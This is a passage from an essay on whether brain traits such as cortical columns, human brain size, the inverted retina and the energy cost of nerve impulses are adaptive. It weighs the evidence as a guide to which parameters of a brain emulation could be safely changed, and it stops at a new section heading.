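A simple calculation shows how much wire this could save. Suppose a flat sheet of cortex contains k kinds of neuron in equal numbers, and each neuron needs a certain number of partners of its own kind. If the kinds are thoroughly mixed, only one neuron in k is suitable. The circle that contains enough partners must then have k times the area, so the average connection is √k times as long. Grouping the neurons by kind would save up to

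1 − 1/√k

of the wire. With two kinds, one for each eye, this is 29%. With eight kinds, for eight preferred angles, it is 65%. The real saving would be smaller, because neurons near the edge of a group still have to reach further for some of their partners.

The best layout depends on which neurons need to connect. If each neuron needs equal numbers of partners of every kind, mixing the kinds is best, because each neuron can then connect to its nearest neighbours. Animals without a map might therefore have neurons that connect less selectively. Rodents have no such map, but their neurons are still somewhat selective. *Interneuron and glial mechanisms underlying V1 orientation map dynamics*, a 2026 review, reports that rodent excitatory neurons connect preferentially with neurons that respond similarly, and that similar neurons form very small clusters. A preference for similar partners is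 therefore not enough to produce a full map.

If there is no penalty for using more wire, the model predicts that all layouts are equally good, whereas axon thickness had a new best value once the limits on volume and energy were removed. The model takes the connections as given, so it can't show whether a brain without a wire penalty would do better with different connections.

### Squirrel monkeys with and without columns

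In 2003, Adams and Horton reported that some squirrel monkeys have ocular dominance columns much like a macaque's while others have none. One monkey had clear columns in part of V1 and no sign of them elsewhere. Li, Yao and colleagues looked for columns in five more squirrel monkeys and found none (*The Expression Patterns of Cytochrome Oxidase and Immediate-Early Genes*, 2021).

Columns can seem to be missing when the method is too insensitive to detect them. Researchers using several methods had found weak columns or none in adult marmosets. But *Monocular inhibition reveals temporal and spatial changes in gene expression* reports clear columns in all 11 adults tested. The method was to silence one eye, then look for the products of genes that neurons switch on when they are active. Li and colleagues also used this kind of method, so their negative result is stronger evidence than the earlier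 ones.

Li and colleagues' evidence comes mostly from three of their five monkeys, each of which had had an eye removed. In these three, the layers of the thalamus that relay signals from the missing eye were visibly less active. The other two had received a toxin to silence one eye, but their thalamus showed no difference between the eyes, so their cortex might not have shown one either, even if they had columns. If half of all squirrel monkeys had columns, there would be a one-in-eight chance that three unrelated monkeys all lacked them. Li and colleagues also suggest that their monkeys may have been related.

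Squirrel monkeys see detail as well as humans do. Livingstone and colleagues showed random-dot patterns to one squirrel monkey and recorded brain responses consistent with stereoscopic vision. Nobody examined that monkey's brain for columns. It may have had them, so the result doesn't show that columns are unnecessary for depth perception. It would be much better to test depth perception in a group of monkeys and then look for columns in the same animals.

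In *Monocular Cells Without Ocular Dominance Columns*, Adams and Horton (2006) recorded from single neurons in nine squirrel monkeys and then labelled the columns, hoping to learn what columns do from the differences between animals. According to Li and colleagues, this work showed that squirrel monkeys have many cells in layer 4 that respond to only one eye. As the paper's title indicates, such cells don't have to be grouped into columns, so the brain can keep the two eyes' signals separate in individual neurons without columns.

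A trait that ranges from clear to absent within a species is probably not under strong selection in that species. *A simpler primate brain*, a review of the marmoset's visual system, suggests that columns that vary this much may be "leftovers" of a partly random growth process. This doesn't show that columns are useless in macaques. Li and colleagues suggest that squirrel monkeys may have their own way of perceiving depth, while most other primates need columns for it.

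The wiring account can also fit these monkeys. Outside layer 4, their neurons respond to both eyes more than a macaque's do. If those neurons need connections with cells driven by each eye, grouping cells by eye would save little wire, and selection would do little to preserve columns. However, the neurons may respond to both eyes because the columns are weak, in which case this explanation reverses cause and effect.

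### How growth can produce columns

In young cats and monkeys, axons carrying signals from the two eyes start out intermingled in the cortex and gradually separate. Researchers generally attribute this separation to the neurons' activity. A connection strengthens when the input and the neuron that receives it are active at the same time. Inputs from the same eye tend to be active together, so they strengthen together.

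Let L and R be the strengths of a neuron's inputs from the left and right eyes, and let c be the correlation between the two eyes' signals, with the correlation within each eye set to 1. In a simple model,

dL/dt = L + cR and dR/dt = R + cL

Subtracting one from the other shows that the difference between L and R grows at a rate of 1 − c. If the neuron can support only a limited total strength, a small accidental lead for one eye will grow until that eye takes over the neuron. If the signals are identical, c is 1 and neither eye gains a lasting lead.

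This sorts the inputs to each neuron, but columns also require neighbouring neurons to affect each other. Suppose the neurons form a row. Each one reinforces its own eye preference with a strength of 1 and the same preference in its immediate neighbours with a strength of 0.5. It weakens that preference in neurons two places away, also with a strength of 0.5. Different patterns then receive different amounts of reinforcement:

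| Pattern along the row | Average reinforcement per neuron |
|---|---|
| Same eye everywhere | 1 |
| Alternating eyes | −1 |
| Stripes two neurons wide | 2 |
| Stripes three neurons wide | 1.67 |

Stripes two neurons wide grow fastest of these patterns. Their width depends only on how far the neurons' influence reaches. The model doesn't measure how well the animal sees or how much wiring its brain uses, so columns can appear without selection for them. Selection may have favoured the growth rule for another reason, such as allowing experience to refine the brain's connections.

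Squirrel monkeys provide some evidence for this explanation. In an animal with a squint, the eyes point in different directions, so their signals are less correlated and the model predicts stronger separation. If c fell from 0.9 to 0.3, for example, the difference between the inputs would grow seven times as fast. Livingstone found large, clear columns in a squirrel monkey with a squint.

Another example comes from blood vessels in the retina, which cast shadows on the light-sensitive cells behind them. In squirrel monkeys, the axons that carry signals from the eyes rearrange around these small blind areas, leaving an image of the blood vessels on the visual cortex. This image has no obvious use, but competition between active and inactive inputs would produce it.

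But activity may not be the whole explanation. In rats, areas dominated by one eye appear before the eyes open, so they don't require vision, though they could depend on activity that the nervous system generates itself. Goltstein and colleagues mention that chemical signals might also guide the axons. A recent model of axon sorting predicts a relationship between eye preference and the cortex's map of the visual field, but they could not find this relationship in mice.

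Even fully explaining how columns grow would not rule out selection for them, since useful traits also have to grow. Selection could have favoured growth rules that produce columns because columns shorten the connections between neurons. To support the by-product explanation, researchers would need evidence that animals with and without columns survive and reproduce equally well, or that the growth rules would have evolved even if columns had no benefit.

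### Moving neurons and changing connections

The evidence doesn't settle whether columns save wiring or are a by-product of growth, and the answer may differ between ocular dominance columns and orientation maps. But under both explanations, a neuron's ability to process an image doesn't depend on its position. The squirrel's sharp vision fits this view, as do the monkeys in which cells that respond to one eye aren't grouped together. The evidence is weaker for depth perception because it comes mainly from a single monkey.

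For an emulation, it helps to write down what determines a neuron's activity. In a simple model, the activity of neuron i at time t is

xᵢ(t) = f(Σ wᵢⱼ xⱼ(t − τᵢⱼ))

where wᵢⱼ is the strength of the connection from neuron j, τᵢⱼ is its delay, and f converts the total input into activity. The neurons' positions don't appear. In tissue, moving a neuron would change its delays, and its axons might no longer reach their targets. In software, an operator could scatter every column in an emulated macaque's visual cortex, and the macaque would see exactly as before, provided that all the values of w and τ stayed the same.

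Changing the connections is a different edit, even if it looks similar on a map of the cortex. Suppose the operator leaves the neurons in place but randomly reassigns the inputs from the eyes, so that neurons preferring each eye are intermixed. The columns would disappear in this case too, but every reassigned input changes w, and the neurons further along would receive signals they had not developed to use. A squirrel monkey without columns is not evidence that this edit would be safe, because the rest of its brain developed with that arrangement.

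Position would also matter if the emulation included processes that depend on distance, such as neurons forming new synapses with their neighbours or chemicals spreading through the tissue. The operator would then have to keep a record of each neuron's original position, wherever the software stored the neuron. Grouping connected neurons could also become useful again if the emulation ran on many processors.

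Biologists have no comparable way to scatter columns in a living brain. Goltstein and colleagues think it is probably impossible to remove them without badly disrupting the circuit, and mutations that disrupt columns often cause other wiring defects. The edit would be easy in an emulation, but the equation already gives the result, so the experiment could not show whether columns help a living animal save wire or grow the right connections. It would be more informative to simulate the growth of a visual cortex many times, with rules that sometimes produce columns and sometimes don't, and compare how well the resulting cortices perceive depth.

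Mice might provide a test sooner. They use both eyes to judge distance, and the clusters that Goltstein and colleagues found were clearer in some mice than in others. The researchers suggest checking whether this variation is related to depth perception. Even if mice with clearer clusters judged distance better, the cause might be a difference in their connections instead, and an operator would need to know which was responsible before changing either.

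## Was the large human brain itself selected for?

Over the past four million years, the brains of our ancestors roughly tripled in size. Bostrom and colleagues suggest enlarging the brain a little before birth, assuming that scarce food and difficult births kept it smaller. They think slightly longer growth in infancy might also be an improvement now. Growing more after birth would have helped the head through the birth canal, but they point out that a slow childhood was much riskier for our ancestors than it is for us.

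The birth canal may not have been the limit. An essay in SAPIENS defends a rival explanation for the timing of human birth, which emphasises the mother's limited energy and metabolic capacity. If a pregnant woman's body can't supply a larger fetus, a caesarean doesn't remove the limit, and extra food may not either. Neither the birth canal nor the mother's metabolism limits an emulation, but its operator would still need evidence that larger brains think better. It would also help to know whether selection enlarged the human brain because larger brains thought better.

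### Brain size and intelligence

Bostrom and colleagues put the correlation between brain size and cognitive capacity at about 0.4. One of their two sources, a 2005 meta-analysis by McDaniel, gave an estimate of 0.33. Later estimates are mostly lower. In *Of differing methods, disputed estimates and discordant interpretations* (2022), Pietschnig, Gerdesmann and colleagues combined results from more than 26,000 people and found a correlation of 0.24 in healthy samples, the same as in a 2015 meta-analysis by some of the same researchers. The correlation rose to 0.29 when they corrected for samples whose members were unusually alike, because such similarity makes a correlation look weaker.

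Pietschnig and colleagues also tried 432 reasonable ways of choosing and combining the studies. The correlations ranged from 0.10 to 0.37, all below the 0.40 that Gignac and Bates found in 2017 by using only healthy people and the best intelligence tests, and applying the correction. With the same choices and more recent studies, Pietschnig and colleagues got 0.34. Early studies were small and tended to find stronger correlations. The first to use MRI found 0.51, in 20 men. Published correlations were also somewhat higher than unpublished ones, so even 0.24 may be too high. However, the review *Genetic variation, brain, and intelligence differences* reports a correlation of 0.276 in a single sample of 18,426 people from the UK Biobank.

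IQ scores have a standard deviation of 15 points. With a correlation of 0.24 between brain size and IQ, people whose brains are one standard deviation larger than average score 3.6 points above the mean on average, and scores among people with the same brain size still have a standard deviation of 14.6 points. With a correlation of 0.4, the 3.6-point difference would be 6 points.

We can't infer from these figures what enlarging a brain would do. Good childhood nutrition, for example, might increase both brain size and intelligence without one causing the other. Comparing siblings removes many such differences between families. Lee and colleagues did this in 2019 with about 1,000 people and found a correlation of about 0.18 within families. This makes it more likely that brain size has some effect on intelligence, though a smaller one than the ordinary correlation implies.

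Genetic studies suggest the same conclusion but are harder to interpret. *Genome-wide meta-analysis of brain volume identifies genomic loci and genes* (Jansen, Nagel and colleagues, 2020) reports genes associated with both brain volume and intelligence. Such a gene might improve intelligence by enlarging the brain, or it might affect brain volume and intelligence separately, perhaps by changing both how many cells grow and how they connect.

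Men's brains are considerably larger than women's on average, yet the sexes differ little or not at all in average intelligence. The review suggests that other features of the brain's structure and connections compensate for the difference in size. If so, the effect of a larger brain on intelligence depends on what else changes with it.

### Guppies bred for larger brains

Alexander Kotrschal and his co-workers enlarged guppies' brains experimentally by selective breeding. Nobody can weigh the brain of a living guppy, so they let each pair breed, then killed the parents and weighed their brains. *Positive genetic correlation between brain size and sexual traits in male guppies* describes how they began with three populations of 75 pairs. For each pair, they added up how far the two brains were above or below the weight expected for the parents' body lengths. In each population, offspring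 of the quarter of pairs with the highest totals founded a large-brained line and offspring of the quarter with the lowest totals founded a small-brained one, giving three lines of each kind. They then repeated the selection in each generation.

Selection can quickly change brain size relative to body size in guppies. *Expression change in Angiopoietin-1 underlies change in relative brain size in fish* reports that large-brained and small-brained lines differed by 9% in relative brain size after two generations. By the fifth generation, the difference was 15.4%, and the number of neurons differed by 11.9%, according to *Brain size does not predict learning strategies*. The slightly smaller difference in neuron number matters for an emulation because its operator would be adding neurons, not volume.

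Large-brained females did better than small-brained ones on a numerical learning test. Males were hard to motivate with food, so Kotrschal, Corral-Lopez and colleagues (2014, *A larger brain confers a benefit in a spatial mate search learning*) rewarded them with a female at the end of a maze instead. Large-brained males learned the route faster. But brain size did not predict the learning strategies of females from the same lines in a task where the correct choice kept reversing.

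Healy and Rowe disputed the claim that larger brains had improved learning, and Kotrschal, Rogell and colleagues (2013) defended it in *The benefit of evolving a larger brain*. However, Kotrschal, Lievens and colleagues (2014) found in *Artificial Selection on Relative Brain Size Reveals a Positive Genetic Correlation* that guppies bred for larger brains also had more "proactive" personalities. A fish that explores sooner might do well in some learning tests without being better at learning.

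The large-brained fish, especially the males, also had smaller guts, and they produced fewer offspring. This is what we would expect if the brain competes with other organs for energy. In National Geographic's *Scientists breed smarter fish but reveal the costs of big brains*, the anthropologist Leslie Aiello said she was wary of extending the conclusion beyond guppies and wanted similar experiments on mammals such as mice.

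These drawbacks appeared in laboratory fish that probably had plenty to eat (in the later reversal experiment, researchers fed the fish six days a week). Perhaps a guppy can only digest food so fast, or perhaps the same genes affect the brain, the gut and fertility. Either would be a problem for Bostrom and colleagues' proposal for living people, because plentiful food might not remove the drawbacks of a larger brain. Researchers could test this by raising large-brained and small-brained guppies on several amounts of food and checking whether the differences shrink as food increases.

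### How a brain can grow without direct selection

The guppy breeders selected for brain size directly, but natural selection may not have done so in humans. Two traits have a genetic correlation when the same genetic differences tend to affect both, so selection on one also changes the other. If b is brain size and f is some other trait, the change in average brain size in one generation is

Δb = G_bb β_b + G_bf β_f

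where β_b and β_f measure direct selection on each trait, G_bb is the genetic variance in brain size, and G_bf is its genetic covariance with the other trait. Suppose brain size increases by 1 unit and G_bb is 1. The cause could be direct selection on the brain, with β_b = 1 and no contribution from f. It could also be selection on f alone, with β_b = 0, G_bf = 0.5 and β_f = 2. The brain could even grow while direct selection opposed it, if β_b were −1 and the second term were 2. Fossils record the increase but not which of these produced it.

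González-Forero (2024), in *Evolutionary–developmental (evo-devo) dynamics of hominin brain size*, built a model in which the brain grows to human size with β_b at zero. The model follows females up to the age of 47 in steps of a tenth of a year. Each female's energy budget depends on her body size and on the skills she uses to obtain energy, and part of it maintains her tissues. A kilogram of brain needs 313 megajoules a year, about ten times as much as a kilogram of ordinary body tissue. For a woman with a 1.3-kilogram brain and a 50-kilogram body, the brain would take about 22% of the maintenance energy, excluding her ovarian follicles.

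She uses the rest of her energy to grow, and her genes determine how much goes to her brain, her follicles and the rest of her body at each age. Her brain uses some of its energy to learn and remember skills, which help her obtain more energy later. Only the mass of her follicles directly affects her fitness, because her fertility is proportional to it and her chance of surviving from one age to the next is always the same.

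Suppose a mutation directs more energy to a girl's brain. She has fewer follicles when she is young, because the energy has gone elsewhere. Later, her greater skill brings in more energy, and she can grow more follicles than other women. The mutation spreads if the later gain outweighs the earlier loss. In the model, brain size changes in proportion to

Σ Lⱼsⱼ

where Lⱼ is the genetic covariance between brain size and follicles at age j, and sⱼ is the strength of selection on follicles at that age. Selection weakens with age because fewer women survive to benefit. With just two ages, the early covariance might be −2 with selection of 1, and the late covariance 5 with selection of 0.6. The sum is −2 + 3 = 1, so the brain gets larger.

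In González-Forero's main simulation, the average adult brain grew from about 0.6 to 1.3 kilograms and the body from about 30 to 50 kilograms, over a period equivalent to roughly 3.4 million years. Women also became fertile later and had more follicles as adults. He started this expansion by changing how the simulated women obtained energy, so that they faced more challenges, such as finding food, alone and fewer in cooperation with others. Learning also continued to bring benefits for longer, as it might in a culture that accumulates knowledge. By varying these conditions, he obtained adult brain and body sizes close to those of seven hominin species. These conditions affected the genetic covariance between brain and follicles, but follicles remained the only trait under direct selection.

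### Was this selection for the brain?

An earlier study concluded that direct selection on brain size must have driven the increase from *Australopithecus afarensis* to modern humans. According to González-Forero, that study assumed that selection on other traits was irrelevant and that genetic covariances stayed constant for long periods. The first assumption removes the second term from the equation above, so brain size can increase only through direct selection on it. His model makes the opposite assumption by leaving brain size out of the formula for fitness, and neither study can show that its assumption is correct.

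The brain in this model provides skills, which provide energy, which produces follicles. Comparing it with the redness of blood would therefore also be misleading, since that colour is a result of blood's chemistry and contributes nothing to carrying oxygen. González-Forero calculates the effect of brain size on fitness through this whole chain, which he calls total selection, and finds that at first it favours larger brains at every age. Many biologists would call this selection for a larger brain. He separates it from direct selection because it mixes what selection favours with what development makes possible. By his definition, a heart that affected fertility only by supplying the body with blood would not be under direct selection either.

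The assumption about survival matters because, if skilled women were also better at avoiding predators, skill would enter the formula for fitness and selection would act on it directly. Researchers would then have to use the model to work out how much of the brain's expansion still came from its connection with follicles.

Other assumptions limit what the model can show about real humans. It includes only females, who reproduce by cloning. It fixes the size of a newborn's brain, so it can't test whether the birth canal restricted brain growth. The outcome also depends on which ancestor the model starts with. Under the conditions that produced a human-sized brain, a different ancestor with a small body lost its brain altogether. González-Forero says the model provides a possible explanation for the evolution of the human brain but does not establish that it is the actual one.

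Breeding guppies for larger brains reduced their number of offspring, but this may not contradict the model, in which a larger brain reduces fertility early in life and increases it later. A larger brain is also an advantage in the model only if obtaining energy takes skill, and laboratory guppies are fed regardless of skill. A better test would make the fish work for food and count their offspring over a whole lifetime. If large-brained fish still never caught up in number of offspring, then at least in guppies, a larger brain would not bring the late gain in fertility that drives the model.

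### A brain–body slope without selection

González-Forero also used the model to see what development produces without evolution. He simulated the development of a million females with random genes, under human conditions for obtaining energy. About 96% ended up with tiny bodies made entirely of brain, and he excluded these. Among the rest, brain size increased with body size as a power law with an exponent of 0.54, so females with twice the body size had brains about 45% larger. The power law accounted for 95% of the variation in brain size on a logarithmic scale.

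Other primates and mammals have a similar slope, though with smaller brains at each body size. There was no selection among these simulated females, so the slope came from how they divided their energy as they grew. This result is another reason to doubt Gould and Lewontin's argument that the mammalian exponent must reflect good design. It doesn't show that real mammals have their slope for the same reason, especially since the simulation used energy requirements and conditions meant for humans.

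Development alone did not produce a human-sized brain. None of the million random females reached hominin brain and body sizes. When González-Forero let the population evolve, brain size rose much more steeply with body size, with an exponent of 1.03, close to the pattern in hominin fossils. In the model, growth rules made large brains possible, but selection on follicles was necessary for them to evolve.

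### Variation in human brain size

Brain volume is highly heritable, so selection could still change it. Miller and Penke (2007), in *The evolution of human intelligence*, used this variation to look for signs of past selection. They calculated

CV_A = 100 × √V_A / mean

where V_A is the part of the variance that parents pass on predictably. Dividing by the mean lets researchers compare organs of different sizes. Miller and Penke got about 7.8 for the brain. If the average brain is 1,200 cubic centimetres, this is a genetic standard deviation of about 94 cubic centimetres.

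They considered this low compared with other human organs, and suggested that stabilising selection had removed people with unusually large or small brains. That would be hard to reconcile with continuing selection for larger brains. But they acknowledged that this measure might be a poor guide to selection, or that brain size might be a poor guide to the evolution of intelligence. The variance also depends on how much new variation mutations add, so a low value could instead mean that few mutations affect brain size.

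Even if Miller and Penke are right about stabilising selection, we can probably infer more from it about recent generations than about the period when the brain tripled in size. A trait can increase under directional selection and then settle at a value where further growth would do more harm than good. Stabilising selection also would not show that the present size is best for thinking, because it would act in the same way around a compromise between thinking ability and the need for food as around a functional optimum.

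### What a by-product would mean for enlargement

A larger brain could have spread because of its effect on fertility and still help people think now. Gould and Lewontin made the same distinction between origin and current use for the front legs of *Tyrannosaurus*. The brain's origin doesn't make it less useful, but does affect how much we can infer from its present size.

Suppose selection did balance better thinking against the cost of food, as in the formula B(x) − λC(x), where x is now brain size. At the best compromise, a little extra brain adds exactly as much benefit as cost:

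B′(x) = λC′(x)

If a larger brain uses more energy, the right side is positive, so the left side must be too. A slightly larger brain would therefore think better, and removing the extra energy demand would leave a gain. Bostrom and colleagues' argument works well in this case, provided the emulation adds no new drawback.

If the brain grew only because selection favoured larger bodies and the two grew together, we could not infer from its present size whether a larger brain would think better, worse or no differently. Selection would never have acted on thinking. That would easily explain why it had not produced a still larger brain, but would give no reason to expect a larger one to think better.

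González-Forero's model falls between these cases. Larger brains in the model do support more skill, and more skill would still increase fitness at the end of the simulation, but evolution stops because no available change in growth would increase fitness. If real brains work like the ones in the model, someone who could add skill without taking energy from the rest of the body might therefore do better than evolution did.

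Since we don't know which history is right, the case for enlargement depends mainly on what larger brains do now. The comparison of siblings and some of the guppy experiments suggest a modest benefit, enough to make a small increase worth testing. They provide much weaker evidence about a large increase. If brain volume has a standard deviation of about 10% of the average, a brain twice the average size would be ten standard deviations above it, far outside the range of these studies.

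## Which verdicts on brain traits have been overturned?

Researchers have revised two judgements about brain traits that once seemed settled. One was that the vertebrate retina is the wrong way round, and the other was that nerve impulses waste most of the energy they use. Both rested on reasonable arguments whose mistakes we can now identify.

### The backwards retina

The retina, the sheet of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, develops as an outgrowth of the brain. In vertebrates, the photoreceptors lie behind the neurons that process their signals, so light has to cross several layers of cells to reach them. The axons that carry the signals to the brain start on the side nearest the lens and have to pass back through the retina to leave the eye, which creates a blind spot. An octopus has its photoreceptors in front and no blind spot. Biologists often cited the vertebrate arrangement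 as a historical mistake that natural selection could not undo. *Is our retina really upside down* (Baden and Nilsson, 2023) describes the popular belief that this arrangement is "a deep design flaw".

The layers in front of the photoreceptors contain many objects that differ in shape and in how strongly they bend light. *Müller cells are living optical fibers in the vertebrate retina* (Franze, Grosche and colleagues, 2008) explains that these objects should scatter the light and make the image worse. But it concludes that Müller cells, which are supporting cells (glia) and stretch through most of the thickness of the retina, work like optical fibres.

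An optical fibre works because it has a higher refractive index than its surroundings, so light that meets its edge at a shallow angle reflects back inside. A cell with an index of 1.38 in surroundings of 1.36, for example, would keep in any light travelling within about 10° of its long axis. SPIE's *Light propagation explains our inverted retina* reports that the glial cells do have a higher index than their surroundings. They are also shaped like funnels, and each narrows towards a few rods and one cone, a photoreceptor for daylight.

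Labin and Ribak tested the idea with a three-dimensional computer model of the human retina. They placed an array of Müller cells in a slightly scattering background, with small random variations in shape and refractive index, to see how well the array preserved detail. Such a model can show that the cells could guide light, but not how much they improve a living person's vision. The evidence from real primate eyes is still limited. *The anatomy of the foveola reinvestigated* reports Müller cells with the characteristics of optical fibres at the very centre of the monkey retina. *In vivo cellular-resolution imaging of retina* says only that Müller cells in monkey and human retinas "may also be light-guiding", and that few studies have examined them in living eyes.

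### An optimum or a repaired accident?

Müller cells could guide light very well without making the inverted retina the better arrangement. Suppose the retinal layers in front of the photoreceptors would scatter 20% of the light without these cells and 5% with them. The cells would then prevent three quarters of the scattering, but photoreceptors with nothing in front of them would avoid all of it.

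Other features of the eye also look like repairs. At the centre of the human retina, where vision is sharpest, the overlying neurons lie off to the side and leave a pit, which would be hard to explain if neurons in the light's path did no harm. In nocturnal mammals, the nuclei of the rods have an unusual internal structure that makes them act as tiny lenses, whereas ordinary nuclei would scatter more light. *Rod nuclear architecture determines contrast transmission of the retina and behavioral sensitivity* links this structure to how well mice detect contrast. However, its reviewers warned that some of the tests might exaggerate the benefit and asked for a discussion of rival explanations.

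The Human Evolution Blog's *Is nocturnal eye shine an adaptation for the backwards retina* (2023) proposes another repair, the tapetum, which is the reflective layer that makes a cat's eyes shine at night. It reflects light that the photoreceptors missed back through them. Tapeta have evolved dozens of times in vertebrates, in very different forms. This is strong evidence that a tapetum is useful, but weaker evidence that it compensates for a backwards retina, since catching more light would help any animal that is active at night. Moths, whose photoreceptors have no neurons in front of them, also have reflective layers.

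A better argument for the inverted retina is that it saves space, especially in small eyes. An eye needs some distance between its lens and its photoreceptors to focus an image. Neurons in front of the photoreceptors fit into this gap, but neurons behind them make the eye bigger. Suppose the photoreceptors have to be one millimetre from the centre of the eye, and the layers of neurons are 0.2 millimetres thick. Putting those layers behind the photoreceptors would increase the eye's volume by 73%. In an eye with a radius of 12 millimetres, about the size of ours, the same layers would add only 5%.

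Unlike light guiding, which only limits the harm, this is an advantage over an octopus's arrangement. So the inverted retina may be close to the best arrangement for a very small fish, while in humans it looks more like an accident that evolution has compensated for well. Baden and Nilsson view the inverted design more favourably and argue that it has many benefits. But they add that evolution might never have exploited these benefits if eyes had started off the other way round, so the starting point is part of the explanation. Vertebrates and octopuses have both kept the arrangement they began with, as we would expect if neither could switch gradually.

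The people who called the retina a mistake were right that evolutionary history shaped its layout. But they were wrong to judge it only by how clear a path it gave light, and to assume they already knew what the cells in the way did. Researchers had thought of the glia mainly as mechanical and metabolic support for the neurons. Nobody could tell how much light the tissue blocked until someone asked whether the glia also carried light.

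### The cost of a nerve impulse

The sodium that enters a neuron during an impulse raises its voltage by about 100 millivolts, and potassium ions then flow out and bring it back down. Afterwards the cell has to pump the sodium out again, which takes one molecule of ATP, the cell's energy supply, for every three sodium ions. The smallest number of sodium ions that could produce the impulse is the number needed to charge the membrane:

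N = CAΔV/e

where C is the membrane's capacitance per unit area, A is its area, ΔV is the change in voltage and e is the charge on one ion. If potassium starts to leave while sodium is still entering, the two currents partly cancel out, and the cell needs more sodium to reach the same voltage. The neuroscientist Michael Häusser compared this to "hitting the gas and the brake at the same time", as Akst reports in *Neurons don't waste energy*.

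*An energy budget for signaling in the grey matter of the brain* (Attwell and Laughlin, 2001) used this reasoning to estimate how a rodent's cortex spends its energy. Attwell and Laughlin assumed that a typical neuron has four centimetres of axon, 0.3 micrometres thick. Charging that much membrane takes about 236 million sodium ions, and the cell body and dendrites bring the total to 288 million. They multiplied this by four, because Alan Hodgkin had estimated in 1975 that the overlap of the two currents quadruples sodium entry in the squid giant axon. This gave 1.15 billion sodium ions for each impulse, which take 384 million molecules of ATP to pump back out.

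They checked the result with computer simulations of two types of mammalian neuron, which gave 330 million and 540 million molecules and seemed to support the factor of four. But nobody had measured the overlap in a mammalian axon until Alle, Roth and Geiger did so in rats (*Energy-efficient action potentials in hippocampal mossy fibers*, 2009). They recorded the shape of an impulse in the axon, then removed a small patch of membrane and put it through the same voltage changes while measuring the sodium and potassium currents. The currents hardly overlapped, and sodium entry was only 1.3 times the minimum.

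### How one number changed the budget

In *Updated energy budgets for neural computation in the neocortex and cerebellum*, Howarth, Gleeson and Attwell (2012) recalculated the energy budget for the cortex. They replaced the factor of four with 1.24, which Carter and Bean had measured in pyramidal cells, the most common neurons in the cortex. The estimated energy used for impulses fell by 69%, and the total for signalling fell by 32%.

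| Use of signalling energy | 2001 budget | 2012 budget |
|---|---|---|
| Impulses | 47% | 21% |
| Receptors on the receiving neurons | 34% | 50% |
| Maintaining the resting voltage | 13% | 20% |
| Releasing and recycling transmitter | 6% | 9% |

The receptors' estimated energy use did not change, but their share rose because the total was smaller. Attwell and Laughlin had expected better data to refine their figures without changing the division of energy much. Howarth and colleagues note that energy budgets for the olfactory bulb and the cerebellum had also used the factor of four, so their figures for the energy used by impulses were too high as well.

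The correction weakens any argument that energy use keeps neurons from firing more. In the 2001 budget, an impulse and the transmitter release it triggers used about 712 million ATP molecules. The new factor reduces this by 37%, to about 447 million. If the benefit of a firing rate x is log x and the energy penalty is proportional to x, the best rate rises to about 1.6 times its earlier value. A modeller who had chosen the weight of the penalty to match the real firing rate would not have noticed the error, because a lower weight would have made up for the overestimated energy use.

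It also changes a prediction about how many neurons should be active at once. Attwell and Laughlin calculated that the brain would save energy if no more than 15% of neurons were active together. In their simplest example, a group of neurons has to represent 100 different situations, each by a different combination of active cells. Choosing two cells out of 15 gives 105 combinations, and choosing three out of ten gives 120. If a resting neuron costs one unit and an active one costs A units more, the two codes cost

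15 + 2A and 10 + 3A

The first uses less energy if A is more than 5. In the 2001 budget, A was 6.4 for neurons firing four times a second, so the best code had 13% of its neurons active. With the lower figure for the energy used by an impulse, the same calculation gives an A of about 4.0, and the best code then has 30% active. However, the codes differ in energy use by only about 4%, so energy gives little reason to prefer either. An emulation's operator who relied on the original figure might have treated sparse activity as a compromise to save energy, believing the evidence for this was much stronger than it was.

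Attwell and Laughlin's old budget had also seemed to match measured energy use. Including the energy that cells spend on general upkeep, its total was about 40 micromoles of ATP per gram per minute, in the middle of the measured range of 33 to 50. The corrected total is 27.2, below that range, if upkeep takes a quarter of the energy, but 40.7 if upkeep takes half, and estimates of its share vary that much. A total can therefore match the measurements even when one of its largest parts is three times too big.

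### Species, cell type and temperature

The earlier estimate of energy use was wrongly borrowed from another species, but energy use also varies between cell types within a species. *Action Potential Energy Efficiency Varies Among Neuron Types in Vertebrates and Invertebrates* (Sengupta, Stemmler and colleagues, 2010) compared models of seven neurons. Sodium entry was almost exactly the minimum needed in the model of a mouse thalamus cell, but about 2.4 times the minimum in the model of a fast-firing mouse cortex cell. *Complementary Tuning of Na+ and K+ Channel Gating* (Hu, Roth and colleagues, 2018) found that sodium entry was 1.6 times the minimum in the axons of fast-firing inhibitory neurons.

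The corrected budget may also rely on a measurement from the wrong place. Carter and Bean's ratio of 1.24 came from cell bodies, but impulses use most of their energy in the axon. In 2012, Hallermann and colleagues reported ratios of 1.8 to 2.3 in the axons of large pyramidal cells. With a ratio of 2, impulses would account for about 30% of signalling energy, which is between the two published figures.

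Temperature also has a large effect. In Sengupta and colleagues' model of the squid axon, the ratio fell from 11.2 at 6.3°C to 3.85 at 18°C. *Temperature-fastened sodium inactivation accounts for energy efficient cortical action potentials* (Yu, 2012) argues that warmth is a major reason mammalian impulses use little energy, because sodium channels close faster at higher temperatures and the currents overlap less. If so, some of this efficiency could be a by-product of having a warm body. But Alle and colleagues found that the sodium and potassium channels in the axons they studied were well matched for saving energy, which suggests that selection had some influence on the channels themselves.

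Alle had started from an adaptationist hunch. "I cannot believe personally that nature would waste such energy," he said, according to Discover's *How does the brain use so much energy*. The hunch led to a useful measurement, as methodological adaptationists would expect. But it would have misled him about the squid axon, where Sengupta and colleagues calculated that changing the number or speed of the channels could cut the energy used per impulse by up to a factor of four. They suspect that other demands on neurons often prevent impulses from being as energy-efficient as possible, so an impulse that uses little energy isn't necessarily the best one for the neuron's job.

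### Why two reversals don't give an error rate

We can't estimate how often verdicts on brain traits are wrong from two that were chosen because they failed. To do that, someone would have to list verdicts without knowing how they had turned out, and then check them all. Orzack and Sober's proposed survey of traits would have helped, but it never took place.

Looking only at rechecked verdicts could be misleading too, because researchers tend to recheck the ones they doubt, as Alle did. Suppose 10 out of 100 verdicts are wrong, and researchers recheck the 12 they doubt most and find that eight are wrong. Two thirds of the rechecked verdicts have failed, but only two of the other 88 are wrong. If researchers were poor at spotting wrong verdicts, most of the errors could instead be among those nobody had rechecked.

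It would also be hard to decide which verdicts count as failures. The inverted retina works much better than its critics thought, but it is probably still an inherited arrangement, so the old verdict was partly right. The direction of the errors isn't a reliable guide either. The retina and the nerve impulse both turned out to work better than expected, but researchers first assumed that cortical columns had a function and later came to doubt it.

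## Could these methods show which emulation parameters are safe to change?

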